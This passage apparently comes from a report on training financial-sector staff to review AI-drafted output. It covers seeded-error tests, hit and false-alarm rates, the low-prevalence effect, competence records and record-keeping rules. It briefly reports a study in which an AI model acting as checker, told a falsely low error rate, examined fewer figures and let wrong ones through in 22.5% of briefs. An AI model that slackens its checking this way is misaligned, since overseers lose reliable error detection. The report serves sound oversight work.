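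In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that made participants think about a problem themselves, for instance by having them decide before they saw the AI's suggestion. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but participants liked the most effective ones least. Bank staff with a long queue of alerts might start entering any answer just to see the AI's suggestion.

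Auditors set a tolerance in advance, which is the largest difference they will accept without investigating. The physicians in these experiments had no such tolerance, so one who disagreed with the AI could simply change their mind. A rule that reviewers must explain any difference of more than £0.3m between the memo's figure and their own before changing either might protect a correct estimate from a persuasive explanation. No trial has yet tested such a rule on people reviewing AI output, and running one would be fairly cheap.

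If an analyst reviews eight memos a day and spends ten minutes on an estimate for each memo, the rule would take up 80 minutes a day. A firm could apply it only to figures that could change a decision and let staff check the rest against the source.

### A training programme that fits the evidence

Everything above supports spending most of the training budget on practice for the people who review outputs, keeping general courses short, and choosing reviewers who already know the subject. The programme below is a proposal that nobody has tested as a whole. The times are starting points for a medium-sized firm.

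| Group | What they should be able to do afterwards | Time |
|---|---|---|
| All staff | Use permitted tools for permitted tasks, recognise common errors, and know whom to ask | 1 hour a year |
| Reviewers | Find errors in one tool's output on one task without sending back too much good work | 2 half-days, then 1 hour a month |
| Control functions | Judge whether the reviewers' checks work, and challenge them if they don't | 1 day, then a half-day when a tool changes |
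| Board | Ask for evidence that review catches errors, and understand what it means | 90 minutes a year |

Staff in the first group should see a tool fail early in the session. Trainers naturally choose demonstrations that work, but a run of successes may encourage people to trust whatever follows. This may have happened to the radiologists in Dratsch's study, who saw ten correct suggestions in a row before the wrong ones began. Nobody should leave the session thinking they are now qualified to review credit memos.

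Reviewers train on the tool they will actually use, with documents from their own work. They would do five exercises:

1. **Estimate, then look.** The reviewer gets a borrower's accounts and loan agreement and has 15 minutes to write down the expected result, the difference they would accept, and the judgements it depends on. Only then do they open the tool's memo. In about half of the cases the memo is right and the reviewer's estimate is too rough, which teaches them how much to trust their own numbers.
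2. **Find the error, then see it.** The reviewer works through 20 short outputs, some of which contain seeded errors (known mistakes placed there by the trainer). The reviewer isn't told how many. After each one, the trainer shows the right answer and the exact line in the source that settles it. The set should include correct outputs that look odd, such as a sudden fall in revenue that really happened, so that people don't learn to reject anything unusual.
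3. **Judge the citation.** The reviewer reads ten claims with their sources and decides whether each source supports the claim fully, partly or not at all. Some of the sources should be genuine, relevant and slightly beside the point, because those are the most persuasive.
4. **Defend or change.** The reviewer has given an answer, and the tool gives a different one with a fluent argument. Before reading the argument, the reviewer writes down what evidence would change their mind. The tool should be right in some cases, since stubbornness is also a failure.
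5. **Work at normal speed.** The reviewer repeats the second exercise with new outputs and the time limit they will have on an ordinary day. If they can find the errors only when given twice as long, the firm has learned something about its workload as well as about the reviewer.

The errors used in training should come from the firm's own incidents where possible, supplemented with errors from published tests of similar tools. An insurer's claims handlers might practise on a letter that applies the wrong policy wording, while an investigator might get a case file in which the AI agent never searched for the customer's earlier alerts. In each set, the trainer should count both the errors people find and the good outputs they reject. The monthly training hour is for new errors, particularly after the supplier changes the model.

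Junior staff need extra support because, in the accounting study, they were less likely to act when the software marked its output as uncertain. A senior colleague could sit with them for a few real reviews and explain why an entry deserves a second look. This won't replace years of lending experience, and a junior who keeps missing errors of judgement should review simpler work for now.

For a team of 40 reviewers, the two half-days add up to 40 working days, which is a real expense. Each reviewer would still get less than half of the 20 hours of training that Qazi's physicians received, so there is reason to doubt that it would work any better. It might, if practising on one tool's actual mistakes helps more than learning about AI in general. A firm can test whether the training works by randomly choosing half the team to train first, then having everyone check the same set of outputs a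 month later. If the trained half does no better, the firm should change the exercises before it trains the rest.

Staff in control functions, such as validators, compliance staff and internal auditors, should do the reviewers' exercises themselves, because someone who has missed three errors out of eight will ask better questions about a team that claims to miss none. They then need practice in interpreting the team's results. A trainer could give them the records of two reviewers who each rejected 5% of outputs, and explain that one caught most of the errors while the other rejected good work at random. The trainer could then ask what further information would show which reviewer was which.

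Board members can spend the first half hour of their session on the invented credit memo for the chain of shops. The memo has two errors, and the loan still looks safe if only one is corrected. Many of them will approve the loan. They can spend the rest of the session asking management questions, such as how many known errors the reviewers found last quarter, how much good work they sent back, and who told them when the tool last changed. Directors don't need to know how a language model works to ask these questions.

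### What firms do now

Surveys mostly record whether firms think their staff are ready and whether people take part in training. Few cover anything as specific as practice in catching errors.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) collected survey responses between October 2025 and January 2026. Of the 338 financial firms that answered its question about workforce preparedness, 10% described their staff as highly prepared for AI, 51% as moderately prepared, and the rest as having limited preparation or none. Fintech companies were more confident than traditional institutions. Only 4% of traditional institutions described their staff as highly prepared, and more than half reported limited preparation or none.

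These are managers' opinions of their own firms, and companies keen on AI may have been more likely to reply. "Prepared" could also mean that staff can write good prompts. Among firms that reported higher profits from AI, 23% called their staff highly prepared, compared with 6% of firms that reported no change, but a profitable project could easily lead a manager to rate the staff more highly.

When asked in the same survey what was holding back the adoption of AI, 48% of regulators named a lack of AI training, compared with 17% of industry respondents. Firms may have trained their staff better than regulators have, or they may not have noticed the problem yet. They do seem somewhat concerned, since 55% of industry respondents named the loss of human oversight, together with the loss of the ability to do the work by hand, as a leading risk.

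The Financial Services Skills Commission's *Annual Skills Report 2026* (2026) draws on 32 UK member firms with between 300 and 60,000 employees. The firms introduced AI training during 2025, but the time staff spent on non-mandatory learning stayed about the same. They counted 70% of their workforce as active learners. The other 30% did no learning that their employers could track beyond compulsory courses. A firm that puts its reviewer exercises in an optional online library can therefore expect many of its reviewers never to open them.

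The Commission also reports that its members struggle to hire underwriters, claims professionals, pricing analysts and auditors, who have the subject knowledge that the experiments suggest reviewers need. Machine learning and AI was the technical skill in highest demand. A firm that spends its whole training budget on AI skills could end up with too few people who can tell when the tool's answer is wrong.

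Consultancies report a similar gap, though they also sell services to close it. In its response to the FSB's consultation, the consultancy Moorhouse argued that firms should treat staff capability as "a core control". It blamed many problems on uneven AI literacy, unclear accountability and a lack of confidence among risk and compliance staff. It asked for training matched to each role, including certification for people who oversee AI. PwC's *FS leaders on their AI ambitions and workforce readiness* (2026) also describes many American financial firms as unprepared for the changes AI will bring to their workforce.

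Time for training may be the hardest thing to find. The Irish Times' *Quarter of finance workers unsure of their AI skills* (2026) describes a survey by Ireland's Institute of Banking in which a quarter of financial workers were unsure whether they had the skills to cope with AI and automation, and almost half said they did not have time for training in these areas. Workers without that time are unlikely to fit two half-days of exercises around a full caseload, so their managers would have to reduce their workload first.

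## How can a firm test whether a reviewer catches errors?

Firms usually record who finished a training course and what they scored on the final quiz. Neither record shows whether somebody can find a mistake in a credit memo. A multiple-choice quiz measures more than attendance, but a question such as "Which of these four figures is wrong?" reveals that there is an error and limits the search to four figures. At work, nobody tells the reviewer whether a memo contains a mistake. Most memos contain none, and the reviewer has to decide when to stop looking.

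People can also pass a quiz without knowing the answers. In July 2025, a partner at KPMG Australia who was taking an internal AI course uploaded the reference manual that participants had to download to an AI tool to answer an exam question (Goreja, 2026, *KPMG partner fined A$10,000 for using AI tools to cheat in test*). This broke the firm's rules. KPMG's software detected it in August, and the partner was a registered company auditor, according to Accounting Times' *KPMG partner uses AI to cheat on AI test, faces fine* (2026). The firm fined the partner A$10,000 and ordered a retake. It had found 28 such cases in that financial year, and the other 27 involved managers and more junior staff.

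ACCA also decided in late 2025 to end remote exams because its safeguards could not keep up with methods of cheating, according to The Irish Times' *KPMG partner in Australia fined over using AI to pass AI test* (2026). Cheating did not start with AI. KPMG Australia (2021) disclosed that it had found staff sharing the answers to a test on auditor independence in early 2020. The firm gave warnings and cut or withheld pay for 46 people, 16 of them partners, and two partners left, according to Thomson Reuters (2021).

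KPMG now blocks access to AI during its tests, which should reduce cheating. But a question that a tool can answer from a manual tests whether someone can find the right passage. If the partner had passed honestly, the firm would have learned that the partner knew the manual, but not whether the partner could spot a wrong figure in a set of accounts.

EthicAI's *Response to Consultation* criticizes the FSB for asking firms to assess whether their overseers are effective without giving them a test for it. EthicAI sells AI assurance, so it stands to gain if firms want such tests, but the criticism is correct. A seeded-error test would help fill the gap.

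### Building the test

In a seeded-error test, the firm gives a reviewer a batch of outputs, some of which contain errors it planted, and counts how many the reviewer finds. A bank could build one for its credit memos in six steps:

1. Collect real failures from incident reports and corrected memos. Common ones include a year-to-date total where the memo needs a single quarter, a figure from a company with a similar name, two swapped digits, and a ratio with the wrong number on top. The set also needs omissions and errors of judgement, such as a yearly cost that the memo calls a one-off.
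2. Build matched versions. The bank takes 100 sound memos and makes a second version of each that contains one error but is otherwise identical. If the faulty memos were shorter or clumsier, reviewers could pick them out without reading the accounts.
3. Have at least two experts check every version separately against the source documents. They must agree that the faulty versions are wrong and that the correct ones are right, and the bank drops any memo they can't agree on.
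4. Give reviewers the time, screen and documents they have on an ordinary day. If they normally use a second AI tool to check the first, they should use it in the test too. If they don't, somebody has to supervise.
5. Score each decision and the reason for it.
6. Show reviewers what they missed, as in the training exercises. Then retire those memos, because colleagues share answers.

The third step matters as much for the correct memos as for the faulty ones, because if a memo assumed to be correct contains an error nobody planted, a reviewer skilled enough to find it will lose a mark.

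Each reviewer should see only one version of each memo, either correct or faulty. If the bank splits its reviewers into five groups and gives each group faulty versions of a different 20 memos, every memo is faulty for one group and correct for the other four. The bank can then see which errors are hard to find and which reviewers miss them.

The choice of test errors can make reviewers look much better than they are. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made an automatic check fail, and sometimes had a defect that passed every check. Participants readily noticed the defects that made a check fail, but they often missed the others, and were often highly confident when they did. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect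 but misread it. A bank that tests reviewers only with broken formulas and error codes would therefore learn very little about whether they catch errors that trigger no warning, which matter most.

Asking reviewers for a reason guards against lucky guesses. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests AI models as overseers, calls a rejection a "right-reason hit" if the model names the actual error. If a reviewer rejects a memo because it sounds too optimistic but misses that the revenue figure is wrong, the rejection is right only by accident. The bank should count these cases separately.

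Planted test items must stay out of live records. A planted memo that reached the lending system could lead the bank to make a bad loan, and a planted suspicious activity report might reach the authorities. The safest method is to run the test in a copy of the review system that can't release anything. The bank should also leave test items out of its statistics on live errors, or the planted mistakes will make the tool look worse than it is.

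### Hit rate, false-alarm rate and sensitivity

Suppose a reviewer checks 100 memos, of which 20 are faulty and 80 are correct. The reviewer flags 15 of the faulty memos and 8 of the correct ones. The hit rate, the share of faulty memos flagged, is 15/20, or 75%. The false-alarm rate, the share of correct memos flagged, is 8/80, or 10%.

Neither number means much alone, since anybody can score a 100% hit rate by flagging everything. Psychologists combine the two into a measure of sensitivity called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

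d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. It turns 50% into 0, 75% into 0.674 and 10% into −1.282, so this reviewer's d′ is 0.674 + 1.282, or about 1.96.

In the model behind d′, every memo arouses some suspicion in the reviewer. Faulty memos arouse more on average, but the amounts vary, so some faulty memos seem fine and some correct ones seem odd. The d′ is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. At zero, the reviewer can't tell faulty memos from correct ones. At 1.96, the average faulty memo seems considerably more suspicious than the average correct one, but the two groups still overlap.

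The reviewer also needs a threshold, meaning how suspicious a memo has to seem before they flag it. Two equally perceptive people can set it in different places:

| Reviewer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer above | 75% | 10% | 1.96 |
| Equally perceptive, but slower to flag | 53% | 3% | 1.96 |
| Flags almost anything | 99% | 58% | 2.12 |
| Flags one memo in ten at random | 10% | 10% | 0 |

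The rates in the third row come from *Beyond Accuracy*, which uses them to explain its measures. The reviewer in that row has the highest d′ in the table but would be very hard to work with, because they send back more than half of all good memos. A firm should therefore look at both rates and use d′ mainly to see whether two reviewers differ in skill or only in caution.

The formula doesn't work for a perfect score because z(100%) is infinite. The usual fix is to subtract half an item, so 20 out of 20 becomes 19.5 out of 20.

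### How many errors the test needs

A score of 15 out of 20 is a rough measurement. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard estimate of the range of true rates that fit such a result, runs from 53% to 89%, so this reviewer may miss anywhere from about one in nine errors to almost half. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, with an interval from 5% to 19%.

To show with 95% confidence that a reviewer catches at least 90% of errors, a firm needs to see the reviewer find 29 errors out of 29. Someone who catches exactly 90% of errors in the long run would find 29 in a row only 4.7% of the time (0.9²⁹), so a perfect score is unlikely to be luck. With 28 errors, the chance is 5.2%, which is just over the 5% that 95% confidence allows. If the firm decides in advance to allow one miss, it needs 46 errors, and if it allows two, it needs 61.

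In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) uses the same formula to consider when an AI tool no longer needs checking. Someone would have to check 352 of the tool's drafts and find no errors to show that no more than about 0.85% of its drafts are wrong.

The 29-error test is also hard for good reviewers to pass. Someone with a true hit rate of 95% has only a 23% chance of finding all 29. If each memo takes 20 minutes to review, 100 memos take 33 hours, most of a working week.

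A bank could spread the 100 memos over a year, or it could measure the team as a whole. If 40 reviewers each get five faulty memos and together find 150 of the 200, the interval for the team's hit rate runs from about 69% to 80%, or somewhat wider because some reviewers are better than others. The bank would learn little about any one reviewer, but it would learn whether its review process catches most errors.

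### What the score means in live work

The test contains far more errors than real work does. Suppose 5% of live memos are wrong and the reviewer performs as well as in the test. Out of 2,000 memos, 100 are wrong. The reviewer flags 75 of these and misses 25, so 1.25% of all memos are wrong but pass review. The reviewer also flags 190 of the 1,900 correct memos, or 10%. Only 75 of the 265 flags, about 28%, are right.

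Because errors are so rare, nearly three-quarters of the flags are wrong even though the reviewer's skill hasn't changed since the test. A manager who sees this may wrongly conclude that the reviewer is too fussy.

The reviewer will probably do worse in practice than in the test, because people miss things more often when they are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and discovered it in visual searches, in which people look for a target among similar objects. In the original experiment, by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

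*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much less willing to report one, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) did not reliably change. Smaller studies found larger effects, which suggests that the published results somewhat exaggerate the effect. Professional radiologists and airport screeners were not reliably less prone to it than novices, so a bank shouldn't assume that long experience in lending protects a reviewer from it.

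The second row of the table above shows what such a change could do. If the reviewer's false-alarm rate falls from 10% to 3% and d′ stays the same, the hit rate falls from 75% to 53%. In 2,000 live memos, the reviewer now misses 47 errors instead of 25. But the reviewer flags only 110 memos, and 48% of those flags are right, so the reviewer appears to have improved.

Boredom probably contributes to missed errors. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for rare or common targets and attributed the misses mainly to wandering attention. Expectations also matter. Lijo had one AI model check another's financial briefs against company filings. When the instructions put the error rate at a tenth of its true level, the checker examined seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of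 briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. People may react differently, but a manager who tells the team that a new tool is "almost never wrong" risks making them check less carefully.

The exact numbers can't be assumed to apply to finance, because looking for a knife in an X-ray takes seconds, while a reviewer spends much longer on a credit memo and has documents to check it against. A reviewer who routinely traces every figure to its source may be affected less than one who reads the memo and checks only what seems suspicious.

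### Test images at airports

Airport screeners rarely see a real weapon, so many countries require a system called Threat Image Projection, which inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who spots it learns immediately that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to retrain (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*).

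They also tested whether inserted targets help people find the real ones. Students searched pictures for a T or an O. Real targets were rare, but in some blocks the researchers added pictures that always contained a target. In one experiment, the same letter was the target in 80% of the added pictures. Students found 78.9% of the real targets with that letter, up from 70.5% without the added pictures. For the other letter, the hit rate rose only from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance.

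A bank that keeps testing its reviewers by planting figures from the wrong year may make them better at finding those errors but no better at noticing an omitted loan. The bank should plant the full range of mistakes the tool makes, and update them when the tool changes.

Feedback on the inserted targets also helped. Students who received it found 75.1% of real targets, compared with 68.0% for those who did not. But Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every trial made the low-prevalence effect stronger, probably because nearly all of it confirmed that there was no target. It seems best to tell reviewers promptly about the seeded errors they missed, and not to congratulate them each time they accept a correct memo.

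This method can also increase false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to reduce the effect, including forcing people to slow down and having them work in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms.

A bank could do as airports do and mix a few test items, in this case memos with planted errors, into the reviewer's ordinary list. The software would have to store these memos separately and withdraw each one as soon as the reviewer decides, whatever the decision. This would measure the reviewer's attention during normal work, whereas a scheduled test is closer to measuring their best performance, because people try harder when they know someone is watching. Becker and colleagues mention a study in which filming people during a search improved their detection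 overall, although it did not remove the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare.

### Weighting errors by harm

The hit rate counts a missed misspelt street name the same as a missed breach of a loan agreement. Suppose the 20 faulty memos contain 12 minor errors, 5 moderate ones and 3 severe ones, and the bank weights them 1, 5 and 25, for a total of 112 points. Two reviewers who each miss five errors both have a hit rate of 75%, but one who misses five minor errors scores 107 points (96%), while one who misses two minor errors and all three severe ones scores 35 (31%).

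The weighted score is closer to what the bank cares about, but it depends almost entirely on three memos, so luck affects it heavily. It is better to seed more severe errors than occur in real life and report the hit rate for them separately. The sample sizes above apply here too, so showing that a reviewer catches 90% of severe errors requires a test with 29 severe errors and no misses.

Weighting might also affect what people look for. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards for different targets were unequal. But a target's frequency had a stronger effect than its reward, so a bank can't rely on incentives alone to make reviewers notice rare, expensive mistakes.

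How readily a reviewer should flag memos also depends on how much harm a missed error does. Suppose it takes half an hour to recheck a good memo that a reviewer has sent back, and ten hours to fix a missed error. Over 2,000 memos, the reviewer who catches 75% of errors and flags 10% of good memos creates 345 hours of extra work, 250 for missed errors and 95 for false alarms. The equally perceptive reviewer with rates of 53% and 3% creates about 499. If a missed error takes only one hour to fix, the totals are 120 and about 76, and the bank should prefer the reviewer who flags less. The bank should tell its reviewers how much harm a missed error would do in the work they are checking, because they need to know this to set a sensible threshold.

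### Setting a pass mark

A firm should base the pass mark on the error rate it can tolerate after review. If 5% of a tool's memos are wrong and the firm can accept 0.5% going out wrong, reviewers need to catch 90% of the errors. If only 1% are wrong, catching 50% would be enough in theory, but any catch rate becomes harder to maintain as the tool improves, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare (the low-prevalence effect).

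The bank should set the pass mark before anyone takes the test, because a manager who has seen the scores will be tempted to choose a mark that nearly everyone has reached. The FSB likewise advises setting performance thresholds for AI tools in advance.

Suppose the bank requires 18 out of 20. A reviewer with a true hit rate of 90% will fail about one time in three through bad luck, and one with a true rate of 75% will pass about one time in eleven. A single failure is therefore a weak reason to take somebody off the work. A reasonable rule would be:

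- A reviewer passes by finding at least 18 of the 20 errors and flagging no more than 8 of the 80 correct memos.
- Anyone who misses a severe error takes a second test made up mainly of severe errors, even if they passed overall.
- Anyone who fails practises on the kinds of error they missed and takes a new test. Until they pass, a colleague checks the memos they accept.

These numbers suit a bank that wants reviewers to catch 90% of errors in credit memos. A team that summarises news articles could accept a reviewer who catches 14 out of 20 errors, and spend less time on testing. For payment approvals, where one missed error might cost millions, even the 29-error test may be too lenient, and the bank should add an automatic check or a second approver.

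### What live figures can show

Between tests, a firm has the data its review system already collects. The easiest to obtain is the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers reject or change. Regulators' advice to look for rubber-stamping relies on it, but two completely different situations can produce the same rate:

| Per 1,000 outputs | Accurate tool, careful reviewer | Poor tool, careless reviewer |
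|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 20 | 100 |
| Errors the reviewer catches | 18 | 19 |
| Correct outputs the reviewer rejects | 10 | 9 |
| Override rate | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Errors that pass | 2 | 81 |

A low override rate can mean that the tool makes few errors or that reviewers miss them. A change in the rate is more useful. If it halves in the week after the supplier updates the tool, the tool may have improved, or it may be making new mistakes that reviewers don't recognise yet. A short test with deliberately planted errors of the new kind would show whether reviewers can find them.

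Review time is good evidence only when it is implausibly short. Somebody who approves a 12-page memo in 20 seconds hasn't read it, but somebody who takes 40 minutes may have been away from their desk. Counting clicks doesn't help much either, because Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed people who described approving an AI agent's steps and asking for fixes without thinking about the content. A change in speed also doesn't show that quality has changed. When Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026) redesigned the screen on which people check an agent's work, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

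Lijo uses a mathematical model to explain why falling review times are hard to interpret. He assumes that a reviewer takes five minutes on average to find an existing error, and that the firm loses ten hours for each error missed. If a tool becomes ten times more accurate, a sensible reviewer can spend about 12 minutes less on each check. If the reviewer merely believes the tool is ten times more accurate, the time also falls by about 12 minutes, but the firm loses more time to the extra missed errors than the reviewer saves, a net loss of about 33 minutes per task. A manager who looked only at review times could not tell the two cases apart.

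Later corrections, such as reversed entries, upheld complaints and audit findings, are more direct evidence of whether a reviewer catches errors. EthicAI argues that firms should judge oversight by outcomes for affected customers as well as by process measures. But corrections arrive months late and cover only the errors somebody noticed. Customers complain about being overcharged, for example, but rarely about being undercharged. Loan outcomes are also a poor guide to the quality of the review, since a borrower can default after a sound memo or repay in full after a terrible one.

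A firm gets its best evidence from live work by having a second reviewer check a random sample of the outputs the first reviewer accepted. If the second reviewer checked 50 accepted outputs from each situation in the table, they would expect to find about four errors from the poor tool and probably none from the accurate one. The sample has to be random because checking only large or unusual cases tells the firm nothing about the rest. The second reviewer should work from the source documents without seeing the first reviewer's notes.

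A firm needs a much larger sample for a tool that makes few errors. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of accepted outputs are wrong, it has to check 299 of them and find no errors. A small team may need a year to collect that many.

The second reviewer misses errors too, and errors are even rarer in work that the first reviewer has already checked. A firm can estimate how many errors the second reviewer misses by seeding the sample with a few known ones. If the second reviewer finds 75% of the seeded errors and three real ones, the sample probably contained about four real ones. This estimate assumes that the real errors were no harder to find than the seeded ones, which is optimistic because the first reviewer has already removed the easy ones.

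## What should a record of competence contain?

A test result is useful later only if the firm can find it and connect it to a particular piece of work. Suppose a borrower defaults in 2028, and an auditor asks about the credit memo the bank approved in November 2026. The bank should be able to show who reviewed the memo, what qualified that person to review it, and what the review involved.

To answer the auditor, the bank needs a competence record and a review log. The competence record is the bank's evidence that a named person may review a named tool's output for a named task, and the bank updates it perhaps once or twice a year. The review log has an entry for every output that somebody checks. The bank looks up the memo in the log, then finds the competence record that was in force on the day the memo was checked. It has to keep old versions, because a record from 2028 is poor evidence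 of what an analyst could do in 2026.

### A record for one credit analyst

This invented record belongs to an analyst at a medium-sized bank, who took the 100-memo test.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Person | Helen Marsh, credit analyst |
| Task | Reviewing annual credit memos on chains of shops |
| Tool and version | Memo-drafting tool 4.2, with the model, instructions and document search in use since 1 September 2026 |
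| Subject qualification | The bank's credit exam, passed in 2021; five years in retail lending |
| Training | Two half-days of practice on this tool, 5 and 6 October 2026 |
| Test result | 19 October 2026: found 18 of 20 errors, including all 3 severe ones; flagged 5 of 80 correct memos; missed two omitted loans |
| Limits of authority | May accept, correct or reject memos on loans up to £5m; a colleague checks the list of debts; a specialist decides on adjusted profit figures |
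| Assessor | Omar Reid, credit quality team |
| Expiry | 19 October 2027 |
| Reassess sooner after | A new model version, a new use, a serious missed error, or three months away |

The task is deliberately narrow because the same tool may also draft memos about farms, and nobody has checked whether Marsh knows how farms make money.

The version entry includes the tool's instructions as well as its model. The FSB suggests that firms track versions of their instructions to generative tools so they can return to an earlier one. Mills warns that accountability becomes harder to trace when models change over time and firms depend on outside providers. With a dated version, the bank at least knows which tool Marsh had learned to check.

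The entry gives the test result as counts, because "passed" would hide how strong the evidence is. Someone who finds 18 of 20 errors could have a true hit rate anywhere from about 70% to 97%. The entry also lists the two errors she missed, both of them loans that the memo left out. The bank has set her limits accordingly, so a colleague checks the list of debts until she passes another test.

Reid isn't Marsh's manager. A manager has a reason to assess an analyst generously, because failing one means finding somebody else to clear the queue.

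According to the FSB, some banks already review AI agents, "certify" them for use within set boundaries, and enter their permitted scope in an inventory of AI tools. It would be odd for such a bank to keep no equivalent record for the person who approves an agent's work.

### When to reassess early

The one-year expiry date is a convention. Nobody seems to have measured how long people stay good at catching a particular tool's errors, so the firm should also reassess a reviewer when something relevant changes.

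When the AI tool moves to a new model version, the bank could have five of its 40 reviewers check outputs from that version, with 20 seeded errors each. Suspending all 40 after every update would stop the work. If the five still find most of the errors, the bank can extend everyone's record to the new version; otherwise, the whole team needs practice on the new errors. Cosmetic changes, such as a new button colour, need no test.

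If the bank starts using the tool for farm loans, somebody should first judge whether Marsh knows enough about farming to review them. If she took a test on farm memos before that, her score would mostly reflect luck.

After an incident, the bank should find out why the reviewer missed the error. If she caught similar errors in the test, the cause may be her workload or the time she had. If the test contained no such errors, it didn't show whether any reviewer can catch them, and the bank should add some to the next test.

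The supplier may change the tool twice while someone is on six months' parental leave. When that person returns, a short practice session and a small test should be enough if their knowledge of lending is still good.

### The review log

A log should provide what the Jersey Financial Services Commission, the Channel Island's financial regulator, calls "auditability". Its *Guidance on the use of AI in Jersey's financial services sector* (2026) defines this as the ability to show afterwards how a firm produced an AI-assisted outcome. This may include the inputs, the system version, the output, and any human review or override. The guidance separates auditability from explainability, which concerns why the system reached its result. For example, a bank can have a full history of a credit score without understanding the model that produced it.

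If Marsh had reviewed the invented memo on the chain of shops, her entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output | Credit memo, tool version 4.2, 9 November 2026 |
| Reviewer | Helen Marsh |
| Estimate made beforehand | EBITDA of £8.1m, accepting a difference of £0.3m |
| Sources checked | Loan agreement, three years of accounts, the bank's payment record |
| Changes | Interest raised from £1.5m to £2.0m; false clause 22.4 deleted |
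| Decision and reason | Rejected the renewal: shop closures cost money every year, so cover is 1.40 and the agreement requires 1.50 |
| Escalation | Sent to a credit specialist the same day, who agreed |

The bank should keep the tool's original memo with this entry. If Marsh's corrections overwrite it, nobody can later tell which errors came from the tool.

A reviewer should also give a reason for accepting an output, since an accepted memo is the one most likely to cause trouble later. A note such as "Traced the debt and interest to the accounts; the result does not depend on any adjusted figure" takes 20 seconds to write and gives a second reviewer something to check, which "Looks fine" does not.

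Software can fill in the version, the date and the documents that the reviewer opened, although opening a document is weak evidence of reading it. The reviewer then has to write only the estimate, the changes and the reasons. If each entry takes three minutes and an analyst reviews eight memos a day, the log takes 24 minutes a day. The bank could ask for full entries only where an error could change a decision, and accept a single line for the rest.

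An agent's log is usually much longer. The FSB suggests documenting the agent's key intermediate steps, including its reasoning for each decision it makes alone, the data and tools it uses, and how it defines success. The reviewer shouldn't copy all this into the review log. A link to the agent's log and a note of which steps the reviewer examined would be enough.

### Records that firms must already keep

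Existing rules require many records of training and qualifications, but none of the rules below requires a firm to record how many AI errors a person catches.

In the UK, the FCA's *TC Sch 1 Record keeping requirements* summarises the records that firms must keep to demonstrate compliance with its training and competence rules. These include the professional development that each retail investment adviser completes, and the dates of and reasons for any suspension of the requirement to complete it. After an employee stops doing the activity, firms must keep the records for at least five years for investment business under the EU-derived MiFID rules, three years for other business, and indefinitely for pension transfer specialists.

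These periods begin when the person stops the work, so a firm may have to keep an early record for much longer than five years. If an adviser starts reviewing AI-drafted investment advice in 2026 and stops in 2034, the firm would have to keep the records until at least 2039. Marsh's bank has more freedom because these rules generally don't cover an analyst who reviews loans to companies. It would be sensible to keep her records for at least as long as the loans last.

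For insurance distribution, the FCA's *SYSC 28.4 Record-keeping requirements* requires firms to record each relevant employee's training every 12 months and keep the record for at least three years after the employee stops the activity. Firms must be able to give the regulator any version of that record and the name of the person responsible for keeping it. The retention period for records under Ireland's Minimum Competency Code is six years, according to rules published by Better Regulation.

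The UK's fitness checks on certain staff, such as mortgage advisers, also produce a certificate that lasts up to 12 months. In it, the firm states that it is satisfied the person is fit for the function and describes the parts of the business they will work in. A firm could use Marsh's kind of record as evidence for the certificate. In July 2025 the Treasury proposed taking these certificates out of statute and letting the regulators write a more proportionate replacement, so firms should check the current rules before building a system around the certificates.

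FINRA's Rule 3110 requires American brokerage firms to keep, for at least three years, a record of their designated supervisors and the dates each one served. It also requires something close to a log of correspondence reviews, which must identify the reviewer, the message, the date and any action the firm took on a significant regulatory problem. FINRA warns that merely opening a message is not sufficient review. Under Rule 1240, on continuing education, firms must assess their training needs every year, write a plan, and record the content of the training and who completed it.

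The European Commission asks for even less in its advice on AI literacy. According to the National Law Review, the Commission says firms should document the measures they take to comply with Article 4 of the AI Act, but do not need external certification. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy* adds that internal training records are enough. It also says a literacy programme should at least give staff a general understanding of AI and consider the firm's role and the risks of its systems.

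That advice predates the weakening of Article 4. The European Commission's *AI Literacy* still describes the old duty to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. Bristows' *The Digital Omnibus on AI* says many businesses found it hard to show they had met that duty. The Commission first proposed dropping the direct duty on firms. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the European Parliament insisted on keeping it as a duty to "support" literacy.

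The advice to keep internal records therefore still makes sense, and fits the new wording better than the old. A list of courses is good evidence that the firm took measures, though weak evidence that staff knew enough. From December 2027, a bank that has to show that the people overseeing a high-risk credit-scoring tool are competent would need something more like Marsh's test result than a list of courses.

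### A small firm with a bought-in tool

A mortgage broker with four advisers cannot run a 100-memo test or employ an independent assessor, but it can keep one spreadsheet with a row for each pairing of person and tool. Each row would list the task, the tool's version, the person's qualification, their latest test result, what they must refer to someone else, and the date of their next test. The FSB observed that some banks with limited AI use keep their inventory of tools in spreadsheets.

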